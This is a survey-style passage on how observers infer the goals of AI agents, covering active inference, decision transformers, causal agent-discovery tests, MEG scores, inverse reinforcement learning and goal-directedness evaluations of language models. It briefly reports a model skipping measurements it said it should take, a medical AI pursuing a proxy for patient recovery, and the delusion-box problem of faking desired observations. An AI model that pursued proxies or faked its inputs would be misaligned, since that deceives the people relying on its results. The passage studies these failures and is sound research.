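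For a single choice, two rounds amount to assuming the action would have succeeded on two independent tries. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number has a similar effect, and Sergey Levine notes that ordinary reward maximisation is the limit as rewards become infinitely large.

An agent that makes several choices in a row can also mispredict its own later choices. In a game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a diamond start wins only a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A predictor conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, because it expects the later choices to be random. If it started with a diamond, however, it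 would keep choosing diamonds and always win.

Retraining helps here too, raising the chance of a diamond start from one-third to one-half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths. In one experiment, a small model played noughts and crosses against a random opponent, scoring 1 for a win and a half for a draw. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

### Mistaking luck for skill

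Chance causes a different problem, because an agent that assumes it will succeed also assumes that its gambles will turn out well. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, while a gamble has a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of −5. The safe action gets a weight of exp(−1), or about 0.37. The gamble gets the average of exp(0) and exp(−10), or about 0.5, so the agent gambles 58% of the time despite the gamble's lower average reward.

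Sergey Levine fixes this by letting the assumption of success change the agent's beliefs about its actions but not its beliefs about how the world responds to them. The weight of the gamble is then the exponential of its *average* reward, exp(−5), and the agent gambles less than 2% of the time.

The same fault appears in decision transformers, which are neural networks trained on records of past behaviour. Each record lists states, actions and the total reward still to come. The network learns to predict the next action from this information, and a user who wants good performance enters a high total. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The records contain these actions equally often, so of the runs that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the first action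 and one-third took the second. A network given a target of 1 chooses actions in the same proportions and earns an average reward of −0.17, however much data it has.

Their remedy, called ESPER, groups the records so that knowing a record's group does not help predict how the environment will respond. It then labels each record with its group's average reward instead of its own. In the gambling game, a group might contain all the runs that took the same action. The lucky gambles are then labelled −2.5, and a network asked for a reward of 1 takes the safe action. ESPER scored 1.0 in this game, while the ordinary method scored −0.02. In Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 and the ordinary method 0.8. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the ordinary method is certain to find the best policy only if the environment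 involves almost no chance, the records include expert play, and each total reward points to one best action.

### Copying someone who knows more

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that sorting the records better would not fix. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records do not show what the expert knew. The expert opens box 1 in half of the records and box 2 in the other half, and finds a prize every time.

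The model has correctly learned from the records that every choice succeeds. When it has to act, it opens either box with equal probability and assigns probability 1 to finding a prize, but it finds a frog half the time. Conditioning on success changes nothing, because the records contain no failures to exclude.

The mistake is to treat its own choice as evidence. When the expert opens box 1, that shows that the prize is in box 1. When the model opens box 1, it shows nothing. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's own actions as interventions. With *θ* for the location of the prize, the prediction becomes

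$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}$$

whereas the original model had P(prize | *a*) = 1. The model still wins only half the time on its first try, since nobody has told it where the prize is, but it now knows this. If it finds a frog and the boxes stay as they are, it can conclude that the prize is in the other box. The original model cannot draw that conclusion, because it gave the frog a probability of zero.

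To calculate the effect of an intervention, one must know that the location of the prize influenced the expert's choice, and a record of choices and outcomes alone does not show that. One can instead retrain the model on its own attempts, because in those records the choice is unrelated to the location. Douglas and colleagues tried this with a padlock of 15 switches. The expert in the records always knew the code, but the model could learn only the first ten settings, because the last five changed every time. Retraining cut their measure of the model's false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's success rate at opening the lock barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%.

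Language models can make the same mistake. A model that guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell may then treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote it. Companies now routinely train their models on the models' own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this helps partly by removing such confusions.

### Preferences as expected observations

Planning as inference keeps the goal in an extra variable, outside the agent's beliefs about the world. Active inference, a neuroscience theory associated mainly with Karl Friston, grew out of the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and mainly processes the errors. It removes the extra variable by representing the agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations, *p̃*(*o*), in which the observations the agent wants are the ones it expects. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) connects this to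 rewards by making *p̃*(*o*) proportional to exp(*R*(*o*)), so the agent expects observations with a higher reward *R* more strongly.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, write the score of a plan *π*, called its expected free energy, as

$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[D(q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi))\big]$$

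Here *q* is what the agent believes will happen under the plan, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc used to compare models. The first term is large if the plan leads to observations that are unlikely under *p̃*. The second subtracts the information that the agent would gain about the hidden state *s*. The agent favors plans with lower *G*, giving each plan a probability proportional to exp(−*G*).

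Suppose the resident has no heating bill and cannot see the weather, which is cold half the time. The distribution *p̃* gives a warm room 90% and a cold room 10%. With the heater on, the room is sure to be warm, so *G* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. With the heater off, the first term is about 1.20, but the temperature of the room reveals the weather. That information is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, which brings *G* down to 0.51. The two plans have weights of 0.9 and 0.6, so she turns the heater on 60% of the time. Without the second term, she would turn it on 75% of the time. She leaves the heater off more often out of curiosity about the weather, though an observer who knew only that she prefers a warm room would take this for carelessness.

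When preferences are written as probabilities, the best-scoring plan can be one that sometimes produces the less preferred outcome. In this example, the state of the world fixes what the resident observes, so *G* equals the divergence between the observations her plan leads to and the ones she prefers. A perfect score of 0 requires a room that is warm on 90% of evenings and cold on the rest. She could arrange this by leaving the heater off on one evening in five, chosen at random, and this would score better than keeping the room always warm. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) questions for this sort of reason whether preferences should be written as a desired distribution at all. Raising the 90% to nearly 100% makes the problem negligible, but a designer who does not know about it may well leave the number unchanged.

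A preference also has to stay fixed when evidence contradicts it, or the agent would learn to expect the cold. Kulveit explains that the theory calls such preferences "fixed priors". On this account, evolution fixed the expectation of a normal body temperature, so a person who is freezing keeps expecting to be warm and has to act to get warm. Other goals are learned and develop from the fixed ones. For example, someone who has learned that they wear a jacket outdoors in cold weather expects to be wearing one, so they pick it up on the way out.

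How a designer writes the preferences affects what the agent learns as well as what it does. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compared four versions of an agent finding its way across a grid in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. The versions with intermediate goals along the route performed best but learned less about how the grid worked.

### Goal-models

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed a looser version of the idea in *On Goal-Models* (2026). A goal-model is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo describes the idea as still unformed, partly because it is not clear what a world model is. He compares defining a world model as whatever generates predictions of observations to defining a parliament as whatever generates laws, which leaves out the bargaining inside.

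One advantage of giving goals and beliefs the same type is that an agent can compare them to see how far the world is from the goal and which parts differ, whereas a utility function gives only a number. Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goals of this kind as "local but deep". A utility function can score any state of the world, but the usual examples depend on a few simple features, such as how much of each good a person consumes. An architect's idea of a great cathedral includes how hundreds of parts fit together. The architect can see what would bring a half-built cathedral closer to the ideal, but might have no sensible answer if asked to choose between a 40% chance of one flawed cathedral and a 60% chance of another.

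Steering towards a goal does not always require such answers. A rocket locked onto a target keeps checking and correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. This works best near the goal. In Ngo's example, a chief executive can keep a company on course in roughly this way, but a schoolchild who wants to become a chief executive first has to choose between very different plans. Ngo suggests that even this choice may be a kind of steering, in which people pick the plans that fit how they see themselves.

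Goal-models probably differ from utility functions more in how they are used than in their form. If a goal-model gives every outcome a probability, the logarithm of that probability can serve as a utility function, as in active inference. This function would be global, giving values to car parks as well as cathedrals. But the architect's ideal was never meant for ranking car parks, so nobody should rely on the values it gives them. A goal-model without such probabilities can't be converted this way, but the agent then needs another way to choose between gambles, which it can hardly avoid in an uncertain world.

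A reader of Ngo's essay suggests that goal-models would help in an ontological crisis. A utility function is like a table of inputs and outputs, while a goal-model is more like the program that produced the table, so a goal-model might keep some of the reasons behind a value when one of its concepts fails. The agent would then have the record of motives that the caloric-lover in Arbital's example lacked.

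Another definition from 2026 applies to embedded agents such as Emmy, whose model of the world includes herself. Her goals are the events that are probable under her self-model only because she will act to bring them about. She expects the sun to rise tomorrow and expects to have finished a letter by then. The sun will rise whatever she does, so only finishing the letter is a goal.

This definition is too broad. Emmy also expects to use up some ink, which would not happen unless she wrote the letter, but using up ink is not her goal. Ward and colleagues' test would exclude the ink, because a guarantee that it would be used up anyway would give her no reason to stop writing. A smoker who expects to give in tonight is a harder case, since smoking the cigarette is probable and depends on what the smoker does, but may be exactly what they are trying to avoid. The definition also excludes goals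 that the agent does not expect to achieve, such as clearing the bar in a high jump world record attempt.

### Wishful thinking

An agent that wants its predictions to come true could make its input match them without getting what it wants. Filan raises this problem with Kulveit using the cup of tea. The person could look at a photograph of their hand holding the cup, which would bring their visual input closer to the prediction but isn't what they wanted. An agent should revise a belief that doesn't match the world, but change the world when it doesn't match a desire. A single rule for reducing errors does not seem to account for this difference.

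Kulveit answers that a still photograph would not fit the rest of what the person senses, and that perceiving and acting differ at the edge of the body, where a light receptor can only signal the light it detects, but a muscle that has contracted to 0.6 when the prediction was 0.75 can contract further. Kulveit accepts, though, that a good enough illusion would work. In experiments where somebody strokes a rubber hand in time with a person's hidden real hand, people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Kulveit thinks people might fall for illusions more often if convincing ones were easy to make. This is the same problem as Ring and Orseau's delusion box, and any goal about observations is open to it, however the goal is written.

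Kulveit also accepts that the theory predicts wishful thinking, and counts this in its favour. People who hope to meet a friend do mistake strangers for the friend, and many of the biases that psychologists have catalogued could come from a brain that has trouble separating what it wants from what it expects. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about humans, but for somebody designing a machine it sounds more like a reason to choose another design. *separating prediction from goal seeking* argues that mixing the two damages goals as well as beliefs, because a mind that avoids imagining bad futures will be unprepared for them. Its evidence is the author's informal observations of people.

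Planning and prediction may be impossible to separate completely. To decide whether to buy flour, a person has to predict whether they will bake this week, which depends partly on their own choice and partly on whether they have flour. An agent that makes many connected decisions has to treat some of its future choices as facts while it settles the others. It therefore needs predictions about itself, but this doesn't show that those predictions should lean towards what it wants.

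### Which part to edit

Millidge and colleagues describe active inference as "contaminating" an accurate model of the world with biases towards valued outcomes, and say that planning as inference keeps the two separate. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) treats the two methods as different ways to implement one symmetry between beliefs and preferences. The choice affects how a goal can be changed later, because planning as inference allows the reward function to be replaced without changing the beliefs.

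Goals represented as predictions often contaminate an agent's beliefs only mildly. The agents that Torresan and colleagues built have one table for how actions change the state and a separate distribution for preferred states. Both contain probabilities, but a programmer could change one without touching the other. So someone can still find and replace a goal that has the same form as a belief.

A decision transformer's goal is harder to edit. The user can ask for a different total reward, but what counts as reward is spread through everything the network learned from its records. Goals like the jacket are harder still, because one expectation serves as both forecast and aim. Suppose an engineer changes the resident's expectation that the room will be warm tonight to "cold". The resident will fetch a blanket if the rest of the system uses the expectation as a forecast, or turn off the heater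 if the system uses it as an aim. If the system uses it as both, she may do both, and the engineer cannot get one effect without the other by editing that expectation alone.

A fixed prior offers a partial way to tell an agent's goals from its forecasts, since evidence should change a forecast but not a goal. An engineer could look for expectations that don't change when observations contradict them. But a stubborn mistake would also persist, and experiments would have to show whether trained networks contain anything as tidy as a fixed prior.

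## Testing a claimed goal against behaviour

Someone who cannot look inside a system can still test a claim about its goal by watching what it does. One run is rarely enough, because a mouse that goes right may want cheese, want to be in the right-hand square, or always go right. Kenton and colleagues change how the mouse's actions affect the world and check whether its policy changes too. MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a claimed goal predicts what the mouse does, without changing its world.

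### Changing what actions do

The mouse on the ice goes where it meant to 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese either by reaching the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there.

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Going left succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. If somebody changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the success rates for left and right swap, and a cheese-seeking mouse that has had enough trials to notice will switch to going left. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it set off towards has the same effect, because setting off to the left is then the best way to reach the right-hand square. If both changes happen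 together, going right is best again.

Kenton and colleagues use a three-step procedure to turn experiments like these into a diagram that shows which variable is a decision and which is a utility, without assuming either in advance. The ordinary variables in the model are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable for the rule behind it: respectively, the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and where the cheese is placed.

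1. Find the arrows. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, vary the first and see whether the second changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Repeat this for every pair, mechanisms included.
2. Find the *terminal* arrows, which mark what a system cares about for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is terminal if it passes two tests. It must remain when nothing further along depends on *W*, and it must disappear when nothing further along depends on *V*.
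3. Label the variables. If a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V*, then *V* is a decision and *W* is a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows link together belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the first step gives two arrows into the policy, one from the ice and one from the placement of the cheese. The arrow from the cheese passes the first test automatically, since nothing in the model depends on getting the cheese. For the second test, somebody could pick up the mouse after each choice and put it in a random square. Neither choice would then improve its chances of getting the cheese, so it would have no reason to adjust to where the cheese tends to be. The arrow disappears, as the test requires, so it is terminal.

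The arrow from the ice fails the first test. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice if a coin toss decides whether it gets cheese, regardless of which square it is in, because the mouse's position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The mouse's choice is therefore the decision, and getting the cheese is the utility.

These labels show which variable the mouse cares about but not which value it prefers. A mouse that avoided cheese would respond to the same changes in the opposite direction and produce the same diagram, so the observer has to work out the preference from the policies.

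Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. The observer must be able to change every mechanism, and the agents must know about each change and respond optimally. They must also break ties consistently, because a switch between two equally good policies would look like a response to a change. No two agents may share a utility. If a robot and a human share one, the procedure wrongly treats their decisions as those of one agent.

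### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

If a rock happens to block a pipe, widening the pipe does not change the rock's size, so no arrow leads into the rock's mechanism and there is no decision to label. Kenton and colleagues use this case against an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which is based on how far a goal helps to compress a description of a system's behaviour. That definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent.

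For the thermostat and the trained policy, the result depends on when the change happens. A finished thermostat or a frozen network does not respond to the change, but the designers or the training process would have responded if it had come earlier. An arrow into the policy therefore appears only if the experiment includes the process that made the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from the process that created them.

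Language models make the timing harder to define. Suppose an operator tells a model that the "left" command now moves it right, and the model immediately starts using the commands the other way round. Whether its policy has changed depends on what counts as the policy. The complete rule that turns text into actions is the same and has only received a new input, but the model's way of getting through this particular maze has changed, so under that second definition the model passes the test. MacDermott and colleagues object to this kind of freedom in how a system is modelled. They show that one can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only when the drawing includes them.

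The result also depends on which ordinary variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves the cheese out of the model, the mouse still adjusts to the ice, but nothing in the model explains why. The procedure then labels the mouse's position as its utility.

An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, shows the same effect in a machine. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed model, the procedure finds two agents. The actor's goal is to follow the critic's predictions, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately, so neither has reward as its goal. In a coarser model that leaves out the predictions, there is one agent, and its goal is reward. Both models are accurate, but Kenton and colleagues warn against a third, which treats the critic as the only agent. That model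 would suggest that the system has no interest in influencing the reward, although the actor and critic together clearly do influence it.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, a mouse on an ordinary floor can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, with both equally likely. It then moves towards the cheese or away from it. The claimed utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

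A perfect cheese-seeker would never move away, so a single lapse would refute the claim that the mouse is one. MEG therefore allows for every level of competence. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, it uses the most random policy that achieves it, because that policy assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) When there is a single choice *d* in a situation *s*, these policies have the form

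$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

The number *β* represents competence. At zero, the policy is a coin toss, and as *β* grows the policy comes closer to always making the best choice. The score is the improvement in prediction over pure chance, using whichever *β* predicts best:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big]$$

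Here *π* is the mouse's real policy and *n* is the number of options. When there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

For this mouse, the best *β* is ln 2, which gives the two options weights of 2 and ½ and predicts a move towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A coin toss would give ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the predicted probability of that move approaches 1 as *β* increases, and its logarithm approaches zero. The score then approaches 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options.

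Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best *β* is then half as large and the predictions stay the same. The score also ignores direction. A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative *β*, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such a mouse a negative score if one wants to distinguish it from a mouse that runs towards the cheese.

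Now suppose somebody claims that the mouse wants the sun to shine. The mouse's actions don't affect the sunshine, so every policy has the same average utility, and the most random one is a coin toss. The claimed goal therefore predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that no behaviour could score higher in this case, so a zero does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. This fits MacDermott and colleagues' interpretation of MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal, since the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence either way about whether it wants sunshine.

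If nobody knows the goal, one can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. They calculated the best policy for reaching a goal region and then enlarged the region from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since a larger region is easier to reach by accident, but the highest score found by the search stayed between 32 and 36. Even when the region was large, the policy kept heading for the nearest part of it. A goal covering only those squares therefore predicted the policy better than the true goal did, and the highest-scoring goal was narrower than the one the policy was made for.

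### Telling a goal from a means

The two tests give different results for the mouse on the ice. Suppose the mouse always goes right, and consider three claims about what it wants. The last two columns show what a mouse with each goal would do after a change it knows about.

| Claimed goal | MEG score | Cheese usually on the left | Mouse usually slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the cheese | 0.69 | Goes left | Goes left |
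| Be in the right-hand square | 0.69 | Goes right | Goes left |
| Choose "right", whatever follows | 0.69 | Goes right | Goes right |

All three goals predict the mouse's behaviour perfectly, so all three get the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues prove a more general result: if a decision can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. They consider this useful, because an observer can look for evidence of a goal for next week in what the system does about tomorrow. But the observer can't use the score to distinguish a goal from the means to it. Kenton and colleagues can distinguish the two, because each of the three mice responds differently to the two changes.

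MEG's other advantages are that it gives a degree instead of a yes or no, comes with algorithms that researchers can run, and works on systems that never adapt. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one gets the maximum score for keeping the room comfortable. A frozen policy that always takes the best route also gets the maximum score. The thermostat would still get the maximum score if it were wired to a cooler, because it would make the room uncomfortable just as reliably. MacDermott and colleagues also add utility to the model as the observer's hypothesis, while Kenton and colleagues identify it among the variables already in the model.

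However, a MEG score holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. Two policies that differ in a single early step can lead to different parts of a maze and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring MEG under interventions, to separate true goals from those that happen to coincide with them. In the ice example, that would mean recalculating the scores with the cheese on the left. If the mouse still went right, all three scores would again be 0.69, but the cheese score would now be for *avoiding* cheese. An observer would have to use the same utility function in both experiments to see that "get the cheese" no longer fits.

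### Many goals, one behaviour

Both tests easily rule out a constant utility function, which fits any behaviour. Under MEG, it predicts actions no better than chance and scores zero. In the other test, an agent with a constant utility function has no reason to change its policy, because it has nothing to gain.

The opposite trick, writing a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else, fits perfectly and is harder to prevent. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by scoring goals only over variables that exclude the system's own actions, and mention penalising complicated functions as an alternative. Excluding actions works well for a mouse, but a chatbot's actions are the words it writes. Measuring its goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little, so an observer has to measure it towards some effect of the text.

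Even sensible restrictions leave many candidates. Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed in 2000, is the task of working out a reward function from an expert's behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in a known environment determines the reward only up to a "potential", a function Φ that gives each state a number. The reward *r* and the following reward lead to the same policy:

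$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s, a] - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s′* is the next state and *γ* is the discount factor. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, some squares in a maze have blue floors, and Φ is 5 on blue squares and 0 elsewhere. The mouse then gets an extra reward of 4.5 for stepping onto a blue square, loses 0.5 for each further step on blue, and loses 5 for leaving. Discounted to the moment of entry, the penalties total 4.5 whether the mouse stays on blue forever or leaves at the next step. However long the mouse stays, the penalties cancel the initial reward, so it behaves exactly like a mouse with no rewards or penalties for floor colour.

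Ng and Russell's response, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, was to choose a reward under which the expert beats every alternative policy by a clear margin. This picks one answer by convention, since the behaviour itself does not favour it. Changing the environment does provide evidence. The formula assigns each reward to a square and a movement together, so if a sheet of glass were put in front of the blue square, the first mouse could earn 4.5 repeatedly by walking into the glass, while the second would have no reason to. The paper also reports a 2022 proof that rewards inferred from environments whose rules differ enough will carry over to new ones, even if some ambiguity remains.

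An observer who can design any environment could in principle identify an agent's goal completely. Arghal and colleagues explain that this requires an agent that sees everything, always maximises its utility and generalises perfectly to new environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

Knowing an agent's goal would still not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what an observer can conclude about an agent's decisions in such an environment. They assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was trained.

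In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, and 40% of the patients are at level 1. With treatment A, 40% of all patients are at level 1 and recover, and another 20% recover at the other level. With treatment B, the figures are 20% and 20%. The AI therefore prefers A, because 60% of patients recover with A and 40% with B. Then a second drug comes into use that puts every patient at level 1.

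Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would do at level 1, and the AI could believe anything about them. It could expect A to cure between 40% and 100% of all patients, and B between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that both fit the training data exactly. In one, A cures 80% of patients at level 1 and B cures 20%; in the other, A cures 40% and B cures 80%. An observer who has only watched the AI at work cannot tell which model it uses, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

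The observer can rule out a decision only if the best case for it is worse than the worst case for another. This is easier if the new conditions were common in training. For instance, if 90% of patients had been at level 1, only 10% would be unknown. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range between the best and worst cases. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any decision if the AI learns only that *something* about blood pressure has changed, not what.

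These bounds get wider when the goal is also uncertain. The AI may have learned to pursue a stand-in for recovery, such as a good test result. If nothing connects the stand-in with recovery, the AI's behaviour in the new environment could be anything. If the stand-in is present in at least 90% of recoveries, the lower limit on the AI's preference for A over B, measured as a difference in expected success, drops from −0.4 to −0.64.

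This weakens the test by Kenton and colleagues, which relies on agents that understand each change. If the medical AI switches to treatment B when the second drug arrives, its goal may differ from the one the observer assumed, or it may have the assumed goal and the second of the two models. The observer can let the AI gain experience with the new drug and see whether it switches back. This is reasonable for a mouse looking for cheese, but less so for an AI treating patients or any other system whose first mistake could be serious.

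### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard make the more basic objection that one can always describe a goal more finely. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later, or it may only want the protein. They doubt there is a general way to distinguish a goal described by a list of conditions from a goal described by the same list with one more condition added.

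An experimenter can usually find a test that separates any two of these goals, for example by offering protein without cheese. But the list of possible goals is endless, so behavioural tests can only compare goals that somebody has thought of. This seems a smaller problem than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, because people rarely need a complete description of a goal. Someone guarding a larder can do without knowing which cheese the mouse prefers, as long as they know whether it will come back tomorrow.

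Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the maze. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, neither the other mouse nor an observer can tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, and the work of calculating both grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring goals among many interacting AI systems. It does not show that the mice have no goals, and the researchers themselves say that failing to measure something is no evidence that it is absent.

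Some researchers would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations and watch for harmful behaviour without attributing any goals, which avoids having to choose a description. However, people attribute goals largely to predict what will happen in situations they have not yet seen. Predicting this from simulated behaviour requires some assumption about what the system will carry over from one situation to the next.

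### Measurements on language models

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it does not really pursue the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model with what its own skills should allow:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use of skills}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

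*R* is the model's result on the task. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's skills should allow 18 cm. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores two-thirds, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm that its skills should add to the random average. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does its best.

In the experiments, the models could measure each block as often as they liked, but readings were typically off by 10%. The researchers first asked each model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers the model would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disruptions during building.

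The tests, run in spring 2025, covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. No model clearly made full use of its skills on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" only partly improved its results.

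The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. It is less clear what that is, because training may have rewarded these models for short answers, in which case stopping early would serve a second goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. All eight models are now well out of date, so the method is more useful today than the scores.

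More recently, Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate to a goal square in mazes it was shown in full. The model chose the best move less often in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was heading for the goal and not just favouring certain directions.

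Some of the mazes also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A third maze had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key.

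An observer could say that the model has a minor goal of collecting keys. The model could instead mistakenly believe that the keys will be useful, since its instructions explained that keys open doors, and a maze with a key in it usually has a door. Kenton and colleagues would recommend testing this by changing what keys do. One could give the model a long series of mazes without doors and tell it that keys are useless. If it then ignored the keys, the mistaken belief would be the better explanation. If it kept collecting them, the observer would still have to work out whether it had a goal of collecting them or was repeating a habit from its training.

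## Matching internal states to beliefs and goals

An observer who can look inside a system can see which state it is in, how each input changes that state, and what the system does in each state, but these facts only describe a mechanism. To conclude that the system "thinks the cheese is on the right", the observer has to propose which belief each state stands for, and then check that the proposal still makes sense as the states change.

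### Reading a state as a belief

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, turn this check into a definition. They begin with a machine that has a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule for the probability of moving from state *m* to state *m*′ after input *i*. A function *ω* gives the machine's output in each state. In principle, one could measure all of this without knowing what the machine is for.

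The observer then adds a model of the world outside the machine, with hidden states *h* and a rule *κ*. The rule gives the probability of each next hidden state and each input to the machine, given the present hidden state and the machine's action. Finally, the observer proposes an interpretation map *ψ*, which assigns to each physical state of the machine the beliefs it is taken to express. Under this interpretation, a machine in state *m* gives hidden state *h* the probability *ψ*(*h* | *m*).

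The observer cannot choose *ψ* freely, because the beliefs have to change as Bayes' rule requires. If the machine is in state *m*, receives input *i* and moves to *m*′, the belief attached to *m*′ must be

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_h \kappa(h', i \mid h, \omega(m))\,\psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h,h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, \omega(m))\,\psi(h \mid m)}$$

The numerator is the probability, according to the old belief, that the world moves to *h*′ and sends the input *i*. The denominator is the probability of receiving *i* at all. If the denominator is zero, *i* is impossible under the model, and the interpretation holds whatever the machine does on receiving it.

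A machine that passes this test reasons consistently but doesn't yet want anything. To add a goal, the observer gives each combination of hidden state and action a reward, which completes a POMDP. Every POMDP has a best action *π*\*(*b*) for each belief *b*. The machine counts as solving the POMDP if it always takes the best action for the belief it supposedly has:

$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

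Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with such an interpretation. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' definition, theirs does not depend on how the machine came about, so a frozen policy can count as an agent.

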